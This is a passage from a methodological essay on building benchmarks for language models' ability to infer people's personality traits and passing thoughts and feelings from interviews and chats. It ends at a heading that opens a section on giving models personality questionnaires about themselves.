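The table lists the traits in order of how far their scores are from the German averages. In both runs, the fine-tuned model's correlations follow the same order, from conscientiousness down to openness. Two unrelated orderings of five traits would match exactly once in 120 times. This is what one would expect if some cohorts had unusual scores and the model had learned which ones.

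The five studies may not all have scored the questionnaire in the same direction. If one of them recorded 1 for "agree strongly" and 5 for "disagree strongly", the opposite of the standard scale, every trait score in that study would be reversed, so that a 4 became a 2. If cohorts with reversed scores made up 61% of a sample that otherwise had the German averages, the average for conscientiousness would be 2.74, as in the Kent State data. The 61% was chosen to produce that average, but it also gives a standard deviation of 1.37, close to the actual 1.30. The same mixture would lower agreeableness and extraversion and raise neuroticism, as in the table.

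This could explain both the weak and the strong results. If a prompted model rated people fairly accurately, its ratings would correlate positively with the self-reports in some cohorts and negatively in others, so the overall correlation could be close to zero or slightly negative. A fine-tuned model could learn which cohorts' scores to reverse. If the participant with the sociable week belonged to a reversed cohort, the self-report of 2.0 would really be a 4.0, and the model's 4.5 would have been a good estimate.

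However, some of the evidence doesn't fit. Openness should have an average of about 2.9 and a wider spread than in Germany, but its average is close to Germany's and its spread is much narrower. Correlations were also weak among the 102 people in the January 2025 study. If they all came from one cohort, a reversed scale would have changed the sign of the correlations without weakening them. The unusual averages may therefore reflect real differences between people, a scoring problem in some of the studies, or both. Each cohort's averages, and the prompted models' correlations within each cohort, would largely settle the question.

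## What a sound interview benchmark of personality would require

A new team could avoid many of the Kent State benchmark's problems by interviewing everyone in the same way and publishing the results for each group. It would still have to choose its questions, criteria and tests, and each choice has drawbacks. Researchers who study automated hiring interviews have tried many of the options, and another team tried many of them when it interviewed more than 1,000 people for about two hours each.

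### Start with the intended use

The intended use decides whose speech to record and what to compare a model's estimates with.

| Intended use | Speakers | Main criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing a questionnaire in research | People from the population the researchers study | Questionnaire scores, alongside ratings by people who know the speakers |
| Screening job applicants | Real applicants for similar jobs | Later behaviour at work |
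| Predicting how interviewers will judge someone | People in the same kind of interview | Trained interviewers' ratings |

The choice of criterion can change the result substantially. *Automated Video Interview Personality Assessments* (Hickman, Bosch and colleagues, 2021) used 1,073 mock video interviews from three samples of students and Mechanical Turk workers to train and test statistical models that predict Big Five traits from speakers' words, voices and facial movements. Some models learned from the speakers' self-reports and others from the ratings of trained people who had watched the videos. On new people from the same sample, the models trained on ratings correlated with such ratings at 0.40 on average, while the models trained on self-reports correlated with self-reports at only 0.12. A model trained on ratings gives an employer an automated version of an interviewer's impression.

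Real applicants may also behave differently from students or paid volunteers because they have more at stake, as *Psychometric properties of automated video interview competency assessments* points out. But recording applicants is harder. They may not feel free to refuse consent, and researchers can observe job performance only for those the employer hires. The design described here is for the first use in the table, and its population is adults in general.

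### One interview for everyone

The five Kent State groups answered different questions, so a model could tell them apart by topic. Asking every group the same questions would make this harder, although firefighters, for example, would still mention fires. Shared questions also can't go deeply into any one group's experiences.

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, used one protocol to interview 1,052 American adults. An AI voice interviewer asked 99 scripted questions about their lives, work, health and politics. The team took the script from an existing project to avoid suspicion that they had chosen questions to suit their later tests. A language model also wrote follow-up questions during each interview, 82 per person on average.

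Follow-up questions bring out detail, but they also put the interviewer's impressions into the transcript. If the interviewer asks anxious-sounding people more about their worries, a model could estimate neuroticism from the questions alone. Benchmark makers can check for this by testing a model on the questions without the answers.

Answers may be very short when people type them or get no follow-up questions. *Automating Personality-Based Employment Interviews* (Sylvara, Wang and colleagues) tested a text chatbot that just repeated the question if anyone asked for clarification. People typed an average of 48 words per answer, compared with 166 in earlier spoken interviews with much the same questions. The human interviewers didn't ask follow-up questions either, so typing probably explains much of the difference. A reasonable compromise is to record speech and give the interviewer a few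 fixed prompts to use with everyone, such as "Can you give an example?"

The interviews may not need to last two hours. Park and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 read each transcript and predict the speaker's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and behaviour. The predictions matched 69.4% of the answers, and 67.1% when the researchers randomly deleted 80% of each transcript, leaving the equivalent of 24 minutes. The remaining passages came from a wide-ranging two-hour conversation, so predictions from a real 24-minute interview might be less accurate. But two half-hour interviews on different days are probably still a better use of people's time than one long interview.

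### Questions that give traits a chance to show

Sylvara and colleagues based their interview on trait activation theory, which holds that a trait affects behaviour only when the situation allows it to. They asked three questions for each Big Five trait. An earlier study used a personality chatbot whose default questions were not designed to probe traits, and PsyPost's *Understanding ourselves through AI* (2024) lists this among the study's limitations.

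People in Hickman's third sample answered questions aimed at particular traits, such as how they had kept a long project on schedule. Models trained on self-reports reached an average correlation of 0.19 in that sample, compared with 0.06 and 0.11 in the other two. People in the third sample also answered more questions, which may partly explain the higher correlation. Conscientiousness was very hard to predict, with an average correlation of 0.01 across the three samples.

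Targeted questions have a drawback too because, as in the guided chats, they can come close to asking for the questionnaire answer itself. Park and colleagues compared all 54,694 pairs of survey and interview questions and removed 27 survey questions that effectively repeated interview questions. Keeping them would have raised accuracy by about three percentage points.

Interview questions that differ from the test items can still draw out the same information, so benchmark makers should also check how much of it appears in the answers. Claude Opus 5.5 did this for 200 of Park's transcripts. It found that people had directly stated their answer to 2.6% of the Big Five items, and had stated or implied it for 53%. The combined share was 84% for neuroticism items and 29% for openness items, probably because the interviewer asked about stress and depression but not about art. A benchmark based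 on that script would give models a much better chance of inferring neuroticism than openness.

### Measuring each person more than once

The BFI-2, with twelve items per trait, is a more reliable criterion than the BFI-10. Among the 130 students in Sylvara's study, its internal consistency ranged from 0.76 for agreeableness to 0.91 for emotional stability. Even at 0.76, the ceiling for a perfect model is about 0.87, compared with 0.66 for the least consistent BFI-10 trait in the Kent State data.

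*The Berlin Multi-Facet Personality Inventory* is a free alternative in English and German, with reliabilities between 0.83 and 0.94 for the five traits among American students. It divides each trait into narrower facets. An interview might reveal how orderly someone is but not how persistent, and a single conscientiousness score would hide the difference. Longer questionnaires take more time and may lead to more careless answers. In one sample of 432 students, Hickman and colleagues discarded the self-reports of 50 who had failed attention checks.

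People should complete the questionnaire on a different day from the interview, so that one bad mood can't affect both. In the first round of Park's study, people took a survey after the interview, and they took it again two weeks later. Predictions from the interviews matched 69.4% of the first answers and 68.5% of the later ones. Predictions from demographic facts such as age and race hardly changed (60.4% and 60.3%), so the interviews seem to have contained a little information specific to the first round. The effect may be larger for questions about personality and feelings than for a survey about politics and work.

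Repeating the questionnaire shows how stable people's self-reports are, and repeating the interview shows how stable a model's estimates are. In Hickman's fourth sample, 99 students answered the same interview questions twice, a median of 11 days apart. Estimates from the models trained on interviewers' ratings correlated at 0.50 on average between the two interviews, ranging from 0.23 for emotional stability to 0.70 for extraversion. The estimates may have differed partly because students told different stories the second time. Averaging two interviews would raise a reliability of 0.50 to 0.67, according to the standard formula for predicting the reliability of a longer test.

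The main drawback of repeated sessions is that people drop out. Of the 1,458 people the recruitment firm counted as finishing Park's first round, 72% completed the second. Those who return are probably more conscientious than those who don't, so the researchers should compare the two groups' first-round scores.

### What people who know the speaker can add

Hickman and colleagues distinguish between identity, which is how people see themselves, and reputation, which is how others see them. Self-reports measure identity and, according to Vazire's model, are most open to distortion on traits that people badly want to be seen as having.

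Strangers' ratings are a weak check on this. The trained raters who watched Hickman's videos agreed with the speakers' self-reports at 0.33 for extraversion and only 0.09 for conscientiousness. A better check would be to have at least two people who know the speaker well from different parts of life, such as a relative and a colleague, complete the same questionnaire about the speaker. The Swiss study that supplied Sylvara's spoken interviews set a precedent by requiring participants to provide their supervisor's contact details. Such a requirement excludes anyone who has no suitable acquaintance or doesn't want to involve one. Participants may also nominate the people who like them most.

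The benchmark should report a model's agreement with each source of personality ratings separately, because sources can disagree for different reasons. A woman might describe herself as conscientious while her brother and her colleague both rate her as careless. She may be flattering herself, or she may put her effort into something neither of them sees. If only her brother calls her careless, she may behave differently at home. A model that agrees with the informants may still be wrong, since it may reproduce their stereotypes.

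With three sources, researchers can also estimate how strongly a model's estimates correlate with the trait itself. If the three have nothing in common except the trait, then

model's correlation with trait = √(r with self-reports × r with informants / r between self-reports and informants)

If the model correlates at 0.25 with self-reports and 0.35 with informants, and those two correlate at 0.45 with each other, the estimate is √(0.25 × 0.35 / 0.45), or 0.44. The assumption behind it is strong. Someone who wrongly believes they are organised will probably say so in both the interview and the questionnaire, which raises the model's agreement with the self-report and makes the estimate too high.

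### Recorded behaviour

Jinyan Fan and colleagues tested a chatbot interview that infers traits "as well as or better than" self-report questionnaires, according to Auburn University's *Auburn professor’s research shows artificial intelligence chatbot can effectively measure one’s personality* (2023). Showing that a chatbot is better than the questionnaires requires an outside criterion, because agreement with them cannot show it. Sylvara and colleagues used academic performance as the criterion and report that the chatbot's scores improved predictions beyond what an admissions test and self-reported personality provided.

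Other results of this kind are mixed. Hickman and colleagues applied models from their third sample to the second, and the conscientiousness scores correlated at 0.21 with students' self-reported grades from high school but at 0.04 with those from college. Sylvara and colleagues found that chatbot scores sometimes added to self-reports in predicting helpful behaviour at work, but people also reported that behaviour themselves. The team ran 120 tests, covering two scoring methods, five traits and six outcomes in two samples, so about six would be significant by chance.

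Park's team observed behaviour in five economic games played for real money. Choices ran from 0 to 1, and predicting the average choice for everyone gave a mean error of 0.28. Claude Opus 5.5 did no better when given both the interview and survey answers, with an error of 0.29. The same information had clearly improved its predictions of questionnaire answers, so a model that predicts those answers well may not predict behaviour well.

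However, one choice in a game is weak evidence of a lasting trait. Benchmark makers should record and add up many small acts, such as whether people arrive on time for each session and how much they speak in a group task. They should also publish in advance which behaviour they expect each trait to predict, because it is easy to find some correlation afterwards.

### Testing on new people and new groups

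A model should never be tested on people whose texts it was trained on. This is easy to get wrong when each person contributes several texts. *Psychometric Evaluation of Large Language Model Embeddings for Personality Trait Prediction* (Maharjan, Jin and colleagues, 2025) treated each of 935,102 Reddit posts from PANDORA as an independent sample, with 80% used for training, 10% for tuning and 10% for testing. There were about 600 posts per person, so if the posts were split at random, nearly every author in the test set was also in the training data. A model could then have scored well by recognising authors from their favourite subjects. The trained models did 45% better on average than a prompted GPT-4o, and some of that lead may have come from recognising authors.

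An interview benchmark must keep both of a person's interviews on the same side of the split between training and test data. It should also hold out each whole group in turn for testing. With five groups, a model would train on four and estimate traits in the fifth, repeating this until every group had been tested. Researchers should calculate the correlation within each group, so that differences between group averages can't raise the score.

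Hickman and colleagues ran a similar test by applying each sample's models to the other samples, which had answered different questions. The average correlation fell only slightly for models trained on interviewers' ratings, from 0.40 to 0.37. For models trained on self-reports, it fell from 0.12 to 0.07. This test is stricter than some uses require. A fire service that trains a model on its own staff needs to know how well the model works on other firefighters, so it should hold out some of its staff for testing.

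A single random split can also produce a good score by luck. Hickman and colleagues used nested cross-validation, which divides people into ten parts and tests each part once, on a model trained on the other nine. The researchers choose the model's settings using only those nine parts, so the test answers can't influence the choice. Benchmark makers should repeat the procedure with different random divisions and publish the spread of results, since two supposedly identical training runs at Kent State gave very different results for extraversion. This takes more computing time, but costs little compared with interviewing people.

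### Baselines

A correlation means little until readers know what simpler methods achieve on the same people.

| Baseline | What a model shows by beating it |
|---|---|
| The average score for everyone | Its estimates reduce the error |
| Age, gender and education | It uses more than demographic differences |
| Group membership | It uses more than differences between groups |
| Number of words spoken | It does more than reward talkative people |
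| The interviewer's questions alone | It uses the speaker's answers |
| Ridge regression on embeddings | Its extra complexity is worthwhile |
| Trained human raters with the same transcripts | It judges the text better than people do |

A sound benchmark would need to compare language models with a simple word count, which was among the positive predictors of extraversion and conscientiousness in every model that Hickman and colleagues trained on interviewers' ratings. Talking a lot may be a sign of extraversion, but a language model isn't needed to detect it if counting words works equally well.

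Human ratings help show whether a low score comes from the model or the interview. The average ratings of Sylvara's three trained raters correlated with self-reported extraversion at only 0.19 among students and 0.28 among working adults. Llama 3.1, without training on the task, gave ratings that correlated with the human ratings at 0.68 and 0.73. The model therefore rated the answers much as people did, and the short answers probably contained too little evidence for either to judge extraversion well. Researchers should report results for single raters as well as for their average. In Hickman's first sample, one rater had a reliability of 0.46 and the average of three had 0.72, so a model could outperform a single rater but not the average of three.

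The 1,000-person study shows how much baselines can change the meaning of a high score. Its early version became known for an accuracy of 85%. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that this is a normalised score, the accuracy of the predictions divided by how consistently people repeated their own answers two weeks later, and that demographic facts alone score about 70%. In the study's 2026 revision, which uses a newer model and leaves out the duplicated questions, the normalised scores are 88% for interviews and 77% for demographics.

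People repeated 79.5% of their answers. Always choosing the most common answer in the sample would match 59.3% of them, for a normalised score of about 75% without knowing anything about anyone. A more informative measure is how far the interview moved predictions from that guess towards people's own consistency:

(69.4 − 59.3) / (79.5 − 59.3) = 0.50

By that measure the interview took predictions half of the way, which is still a substantial gain.

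The study's Big Five correlations need even more care. Predictions from interviews reached 0.83, but those from demographics alone reached 0.73. The researchers calculated a correlation across each person's five trait scores and then averaged over people. Most people rate themselves higher on agreeableness than on neuroticism, so a program that gave everyone the same typical profile would also do well. These figures can't be compared with correlations across people, which the rest of the literature reports. The average errors are easier to interpret. On a five-point scale, the error was 0.65 for demographics, the same as giving everyone the sample average. It was 0.57 for interviews and 0.30 when people answered the questions a second time, so interviews closed less than a quarter of the gap between guessing the average and matching people's own consistency.

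Benchmark makers should also publish every correlation between traits and between methods. Sylvara and colleagues found that their chatbot scores distinguished one trait from another only to a limited extent. An average correlation for each trait would have hidden this.

### How many people to interview

Researchers can calculate the uncertainty in a correlation with Fisher's transformation, which converts r into a number with a nearly constant standard error:

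z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)]

95% interval for z = z ± 1.96 / √(n − 3)

To calculate a 95% confidence interval for a correlation r, researchers can convert r to Fisher's z, add and subtract a margin of 1.96/√(n − 3), and convert both ends back to correlations. For r = 0.25, z is 0.255. With all 518 people in the Kent State data, the margin is 0.086 and the interval for r runs from 0.17 to 0.33. With the 104 people in a 20% test set, the margin is 0.195 and the interval runs from 0.06 to 0.42. The smaller test can't distinguish a nearly useless model from one of the better ones in the literature.

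Cross-validation is valuable partly because it tests everyone, which brings the interval close to the narrower one. Testing each group separately loses little precision. With five groups of about 104 people each, researchers could average the five z values, and the margin would be 0.087.

Narrowing the interval to between 0.20 and 0.30 would take about 1,350 people. Park and colleagues paid participants $60 for the first round and $30 for the second. With the same pay and dropout rate, a team would need about 1,875 people in the first round and would pay participants about $153,000 in total, before bonuses, recruitment fees and payments to informants. Shorter interviews would reduce the cost.

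### Equal accuracy across groups

An overall correlation can hide poor results for some people, so researchers should report the correlation and the average error for each large demographic group. They should also check whether the model scores one group too high or too low.

Small benchmarks can't reliably show whether a model is more accurate for one group than another. If 518 people were half men and half women, a model's predictions could correlate at 0.25 with one group's scores and 0.40 with the other's, and the difference would just miss statistical significance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 0.25 and 0.35, researchers would need about 1,300 people in each group. For smaller minorities, they would have to recruit extra participants or admit that the benchmark is too small to answer the question.

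A gap in accuracy between groups can reflect how consistently people answer, not just how well the model predicts. In Park's study, predictions from demographics were 7.9 percentage points more accurate for the best-predicted political group than for the worst. Adding interviews and survey answers reduced this gap to 5.2 points, the same as the gap in how consistently the groups repeated their own answers. But interviews alone doubled the gap between racial groups, from 1.8 to 3.6 points, so more information about individuals doesn't guarantee more equal accuracy.

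Makers of a benchmark for hiring would also have to test whether applicants can fake their answers. Medical Xpress (2023) lists faking and fairness to minority groups as open questions about Fan's chatbot. To study faking, researchers could ask a random half of participants to answer as if they badly wanted a particular job, then compare the personality estimates for the two halves.

### Who should have access to the interviews

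A life story can identify the person who tells it even after software has replaced every name. Park and colleagues told participants that "achieving complete anonymity remains challenging" and let them withdraw their data for 25 years. They have made their code public and let academics apply for the de-identified survey answers, but they have not released the interviews. When Hickman and colleagues asked to share videos from their third sample, 110 of the 317 students with usable recordings agreed.

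Sharing summaries instead of transcripts wouldn't remove the risk of identifying participants. Bullet-point summaries of Park's interviews gave almost the same accuracy as the full text (68.7% against 69.4%) because they keep the facts of a person's life, and those facts could also identify the person.

Open data would make mistakes much easier to find. Outsiders could quickly check, for example, whether one of the Kent State groups had used a reversed scale. But once people have downloaded the interviews, no one can reliably delete the data of a participant who withdraws. Companies may also train models on the transcripts and scores, deliberately or not, and those models could reproduce the answers from their training data.

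Alternatively, a custodian such as a university archive could keep the test set hidden. Researchers would send in their models or prompts, and the custodian would run them and return only the scores. Many of the best models run only on their makers' computers, so the custodian would need contracts that forbid the makers from storing the transcripts or training on them. Participants would also have to agree to this use.

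Even a hidden test set becomes less reliable with repeated use, because the best of many submissions can score well by chance. If 20 teams submitted models with no skill, the best would score about 0.18 on average in a test with 104 people, and about 0.05 with 1,350. The custodian should limit how often each team can submit and publish every result. It should also add new interviews periodically to check whether earlier scores hold for people no model could have seen.

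A custodian makes replication harder, because outsiders have to trust its data and scoring. The makers could reduce that problem by publishing the interview script, scoring code and average scores for each group, along with a small set of transcripts from people who specifically agreed to open release. Those people may be unusually outgoing or trusting, so their transcripts would suit developing methods but not the final test. An independent team should also have supervised access to the hidden interviews to check the scoring and repeat the main analysis.

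## What a benchmark of passing thoughts and feelings would require

An interview benchmark with a good questionnaire could test whether a model can identify people who are prone to guilt, but not whether it can infer how the writer of the party message felt at Leo's that evening. A trait score is the same before, during and after the party, so it can't be the reference answer to a question about any one of those times. Calm people sometimes panic, and a model that correctly identified such a moment would lose marks if the criterion were a low neuroticism score.

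Rating the whole evening once has a similar drawback. Someone who was uneasy at nine and delighted by midnight might call the evening "fairly good", which describes neither time. To score a claim about a moment, researchers need that person's own report of the moment. Hodges, Kezer and colleagues (2024) explain in *Exploring Actual and Presumed Links between Accurately Inferring Contents of Other People's Minds* that researchers can check a judgement of personality against self-reports, acquaintances or other measures, but for thoughts and feelings they more or less have to rely on the person who had them.

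### The empathic-accuracy method

The psychologist William Ickes and colleagues developed the best-known way to collect such reports. Ickes told Bye (2011) that the idea followed about ten years of recording how much people in a laboratory looked and smiled at each other, which left out what was going on in their minds. The method has four steps.

1. Two people talk while a camera records them.
2. Immediately afterwards, each watches the recording alone, stops it wherever they remember having a thought or feeling, and writes that down. In some versions, the researchers stop it at fixed intervals.
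3. An observer watches the same recording, which stops at the same points, and writes down what the person was probably thinking or feeling. The observer can be the conversation partner or a stranger.
4. Raters compare each guess with the report. A common scale gives 0 for different content, 1 for similar content and 2 for essentially the same content. The observer's score is the percentage of possible points earned.

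Ickes called the result empathic accuracy. Some researchers now prefer "inferential accuracy" because the skill need not be used kindly. *Inferential accuracy in classroom contexts* gives the example of a poker player who uses it to take an opponent's money.

Scores depend on how strict the raters are. Hall and Schmid Mast (2007), in *Sources of Accuracy in the Empathic Accuracy Paradigm*, describe a person who reported feeling "BORED!". The guess "calm, just listening; no emotion" earned one point of two, which seems generous. The guess "bored and uncomfortable" earned both points, although the person hadn't mentioned discomfort. A language model that listed several feelings each time would do well under such a rule. Hodges and Kezer (2021), in *It Is Hard to Read Minds without Words*, used a stricter rule that gave full marks only if nothing in the guess was incorrect.

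In another method, people watch a recording of themselves and move a slider to show how positive or negative they felt, and observers do the same. Accuracy is usually the correlation between the two sets of ratings over time. Hodges and colleagues know of one study that used both methods, and the two scores were uncorrelated. A model that tracks how positive or negative a speaker feels may therefore be poor at inferring what the speaker is thinking about.

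### How much people can infer

Ickes told Bye that strangers average about 20% on his measure, close friends average about 30%, and hardly anyone scores above 60%. Friends do better largely because they know about each other's lives, and a model reading a single transcript lacks this knowledge. In *Empathic Accuracy and Observed Demand Behavior in Couples*, men averaged only 20% when inferring their partners' thoughts. In the study by Hodges and Kezer, American students who watched interviews with Middle Eastern men averaged 9%.

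The experiment by Hall and Schmid Mast is especially useful for testing language models because one group of observers had only a transcript. The test consisted of 16 thoughts and feelings that six students reported after a competitive discussion about films. The table shows the scores of observers who had to infer both thoughts and feelings.

| What the observers had | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
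| Video with sound | 28% |
| Sound only | 28% |
| Transcript | 19% |
| Silent video | 13% |
| Guesses matched to the wrong moments | 6% |

For the last row, the researchers shuffled 17 observers' guesses among the 16 moments. Some guesses still earned points because people in the same situation often have similar thoughts.

A model that scored 19% on these transcripts would be far below a perfect score, but it would have inferred as much as people did from the same words. Comparing it with people who heard the students' voices would be unfair. Each excerpt lasted only about half a minute, so longer transcripts might allow better guesses.

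Human readers can help identify items that nobody could be expected to answer, though their accuracy isn't an upper limit, since a model could notice clues that people miss. Suppose 20 people read each transcript, and each has a 5% chance of matching the report by luck. At least one of them would match it by luck on about 64% of items, so a single correct guess is weak evidence that the transcript contained the answer. Five or more would match it by luck on only about 0.3% of items.

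That calculation assumes that lucky guesses are independent, which stereotypes make unlikely. In *Reading Between the Minds*, observers inferred the thoughts of new mothers, and guesses that fitted the stereotype of new mothers were more accurate. Hodges and Kezer expected stereotypes to reduce accuracy for Middle Eastern men, but stereotypes increased it for them too. A benchmark should therefore also test a group of readers and the model with only the topic and a short description of the speaker. If "tired but in love with the baby" scores equally well without the transcript, the model has shown that it knows about new mothers in general.

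### Recordings with speakers' own reports

*Modeling emotion in complex stories* (Ong, Wu and colleagues, 2019) introduced the Stanford Emotional Narratives Dataset (SEND), which contains 193 video clips of 49 people describing important events in their lives. After recording their stories, the speakers watched the videos and used a slider, sampled every half second, to show how they had felt while telling them. These first-party labels are tied to particular moments, but they record only how positive or negative the feeling was.

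Ong and colleagues recruited 700 Mechanical Turk workers to rate the speakers' feelings, and scored their models against a weighted average of those ratings rather than the speakers' own ratings. They reasoned that speakers know how the story ends and can feel their own bodies, while a computer has only outward signs. That is a good reason to report how well human observers do, but observers' impressions still don't measure what speakers felt. The paper's "human benchmark", a concordance correlation of 0.50 on the test videos, measures how well one observer agrees with the others, so a model that reaches it predicts observers' ratings as well as a typical observer does.

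The CANDOR corpus contains 1,656 video calls between strangers, averaging 31 minutes. *Language measures correlate with other measures used to study emotion* (Munin, Ong and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants rated how positive they felt just before and just after the call. After the call, they also rated how they had felt during it. That last rating is a single number for half an hour of conversation, so it can't show whether a model noticed that a remark in the tenth minute hurt someone.

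Munin and colleagues compared these reports with simple measures of how positive people's words were. The measures correlated with speakers' own ratings at 0.51 to 0.64 in SEND, but with ratings of the whole call at only −0.13 to 0.04 in CANDOR. The CANDOR correlations may be lower because people judge a long conversation mainly by its most intense moment and its end, or because small talk reveals less about feelings than a story does. SEND also uses clips selected for being emotional, which makes high correlations more likely. Both analyses used one average per recording, so even a correlation of 0.64 shows only that words can distinguish a story about a happy event, such as getting a puppy, from one about an unhappy event, such as an injury.

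In the Ulm State of Mind corpus, 100 speakers each told two negative and two positive five-minute stories, and rated their feelings before and after each one (*Modeling user context for valence prediction from narratives*, 2019). These ratings are closer together in time than CANDOR's, but they still don't record what speakers felt while telling a story.

Two recent text-based projects come closer to Ickes's method. For *Proactive Conversational Agents with Inner Thoughts* (2025), 24 people held ten-minute Slack chats in groups of three. After each chat, they reviewed it message by message and reported what they had been thinking, whether they had wanted to say it, and why. Because the chats were typed, a model can read exactly what the other participants read. There were only eight groups, mostly of people who knew each other well, so the data are too limited for a general benchmark.

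*ThoughtTrace* is much larger. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) had 1,058 people chat with one of 20 language models about tasks they chose themselves, and privately note their reasons for sending messages and their reactions to the replies. This produced 10,174 reported thoughts, each attached to one message. In one example, a user asks for help preparing for a trip, and the note shows that the user is anxious and has rarely travelled abroad. Users could leave messages unmarked, so a missing note doesn't mean the user had no thought.

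### How language models have scored

Few studies have yet tested language models directly against such reports. Jin and colleagues report that leading models had difficulty inferring users' thoughts from the conversation. Whether this is a weakness of the models depends on how well people do with the same messages.

El-Tawil and colleagues tested the open model gpt-oss-20B, without training it on the task, on transcripts of monologues whose speakers had rated their feelings immediately afterwards. The model's ratings had a concordance with the speakers' own of 0.34 for how positive they felt and 0.04 for how excited they felt. On positivity, the model did about as well as outside observers, whose averaged ratings had a concordance of 0.35 with the speakers' own.

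The 0.8 it reached on the most personally significant monologues needs more caution, because the same model rated their significance and may have given higher ratings to those whose feelings it could infer most easily. The researchers knew of only two audio datasets with self-ratings of this kind, but SEND and the Ulm recordings also have them, so others could repeat the test.

Models do far better on conventional tests of emotional intelligence. In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) found that six models averaged 81% on five such tests, compared with 56% for people. These are standardised tests with an answer key, so the result doesn't show that the models could tell what a particular person had felt. Hodges and colleagues know of only a few human studies that measured both skill at inferring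 thoughts and performance on common tests of reading nonverbal cues, and in those studies the two were unrelated.

### When the report itself is wrong

People who review a recording of themselves may infer what they were thinking instead of remembering it. If Ruth hears herself say "fine" in a flat voice, she may conclude that she was annoyed. Her report would then rest on the same evidence the observer has, which would inflate the observer's accuracy score. Hall and Schmid Mast told participants to report only what they distinctly remembered, but acknowledge that this can't entirely rule out the problem. Benchmark makers could also ask how sure people are of each memory and check whether models do better on the uncertain ones, which would suggest that some of those memories were reconstructed.

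Reporting thoughts during the conversation relies less on memory but may change what happens next. A user who has just written "too generic" in a private note may be more likely to ask for details. Jin and colleagues found that knowing users' thoughts improved predictions of their behaviour by a relative 41.7%. The thoughts clearly contain useful information, but some of the gain could come from writing them down. Having a random half of users chat without taking notes would show whether note-taking changes their messages. Frequent questions about feelings may also weaken the ratings people give, according to research that Munin and colleagues cite.

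Some people will leave out thoughts that are unkind or embarrassing, or replace them with safer ones. Separate rooms and a promise that the partner will never see the reports should help. Participants should also be able to mark a moment as "a thought I'd rather not describe". Researchers can't score these moments, but they can count them and avoid treating them as moments without thoughts.

Even frank people with good memories may be wrong about themselves. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) cites several works on unreliable self-reports, including one from 1977 in which the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often misidentify the causes of their own behaviour. The reasons in *ThoughtTrace* are therefore probably less trustworthy than the reactions, since a person can report "I found this reply too long" without having to work out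 why they acted.

People are also poor judges of how they come across. In *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026), 968 people rated their own empathy after conversations, including how well they had shown understanding. Their ratings were almost unrelated to a language model's assessment of what they had said (R² of 0.027 or less). Speakers have no special authority on whether they showed understanding, because that is visible behaviour, so a benchmark should use self-reports only for what was in the person's mind.

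Many thoughts don't show in what a person says. One man in Hodges and Kezer's study said he didn't like to describe himself, but reported thinking about a recent idea, "don't follow yourself". Another said he was trying to think of an English word and reported thinking exactly that. Raters scored how closely each thought matched what the man had said, and the average was only 0.73 out of 3. Benchmark makers should publish this rating for every item, because a model that succeeds only when people say what they are thinking may be doing little more than paraphrasing.

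### Beliefs that can be checked

The party message contains a belief and a possible feeling, which need different evidence. To find out whether Marta thought the writer was at home asleep, a researcher could ask her that night and also look for a text from her asking Leo where the writer was. The main evidence for whether the writer felt guilty is the writer's own report. A racing heart might show that the writer was agitated, but it wouldn't distinguish guilt from excitement.

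Researchers can make beliefs easier to check by controlling who receives which information, as in written stories about false beliefs. Real people may ignore or forget what they are shown, so each person should also answer a short factual question about it in private. If the answer doesn't match the record of what that person was shown, the researchers should discard the item or investigate it. The benchmark should score knowledge and feelings separately, because a wrong answer about what someone knows is more clearly the model's mistake than a wrong answer about what they feel.

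### One item from recording to score

Suppose Ruth and Owen, who have just met, plan a day trip together in a ten-minute text chat. Beforehand, the researchers show only Ruth a notice that the last train home leaves at nine. Ruth suggests a museum twice, and Owen talks about restaurants both times. He then proposes dinner at half past eight, and Ruth replies, "Sure, whatever you think."

As soon as the chat ends, Ruth rereads it alone. She marks that reply and writes, "Annoyed. He's ignored the museum twice." She says she remembers the feeling clearly. Owen, asked separately about the trains, says he doesn't know when the last one leaves. A rater compares Ruth's report with her messages and gives her 1 out of 3 for how openly she expressed her annoyance.

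The researchers cut the transcript right after Ruth's reply so that later messages can't reveal the answer. They give it to the model and 20 human readers and ask them to say, in one sentence, what Ruth was thinking or feeling when she replied. They also ask whether Owen knew, when he proposed dinner, that the last train left at nine. In other pairs in the benchmark, both people see the notice, so a model that always answers "no" will get some answers wrong.

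The model's first answer is that Ruth is irritated because Owen keeps passing over her idea, and its second is that Owen didn't know about the train. Three raters, who don't know which answers came from a model, give the first answer 2, 2 and 1 points, for a score of 5 out of 6, or 83%. The human readers average 25%, and another group who know only that two strangers are planning a trip average 5%. The second answer is correct because it matches both the record and Owen's own reply.

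The model clearly did well on this item, but one success could be luck. Items from the same speaker tend to be similarly easy or hard. In Hodges and Kezer's data, differences between speakers accounted for about 8% of the variation in accuracy. At that rate, ten items from each of 100 speakers would estimate average accuracy about as precisely as one item from each of 580 speakers.

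## When the language model is the one being tested

When a model fills in a personality questionnaire about itself, its answers need checking. Ruth's note about her annoyance carried some authority because she felt it, but a model's statement that it "is relaxed, handles stress well" carries none until someone shows that the answer is related to something else about the model.

### What the answers would have to show

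In a typical study, the researcher puts one statement into a prompt with a rating scale and asks for a number. Many researchers open a new conversation for each statement, so that earlier answers can't influence later ones. They also repeat each question and average the answers. If p(k) is the probability that a model gives answer k, its average over many runs approaches

expected score = Σ k × p(k)

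A model that answers 4 on 70% of runs and 5 on 30% has an expected score of 4.3. More runs give a more precise estimate of this score, but only for that wording of the question.

A disposition in a model would be a tendency to behave in a certain way across ordinary situations. If a questionnaire measures one, the score should stay much the same when researchers change irrelevant details of the prompt, and models with different scores should behave differently in ordinary use. On the causal account of Borsboom and colleagues, the tendency should also cause the answers. It might not, because a model could learn to call itself cautious from examples of how assistants describe themselves, and learn how often to refuse requests from quite different examples.

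A test score doesn't show whether a model has any inner experience, however well or poorly the score predicts behaviour. A model might reliably warn users about risks without feeling anxious, and it might agree that it "gets nervous easily" because people often write such sentences.

### The case for giving models questionnaires

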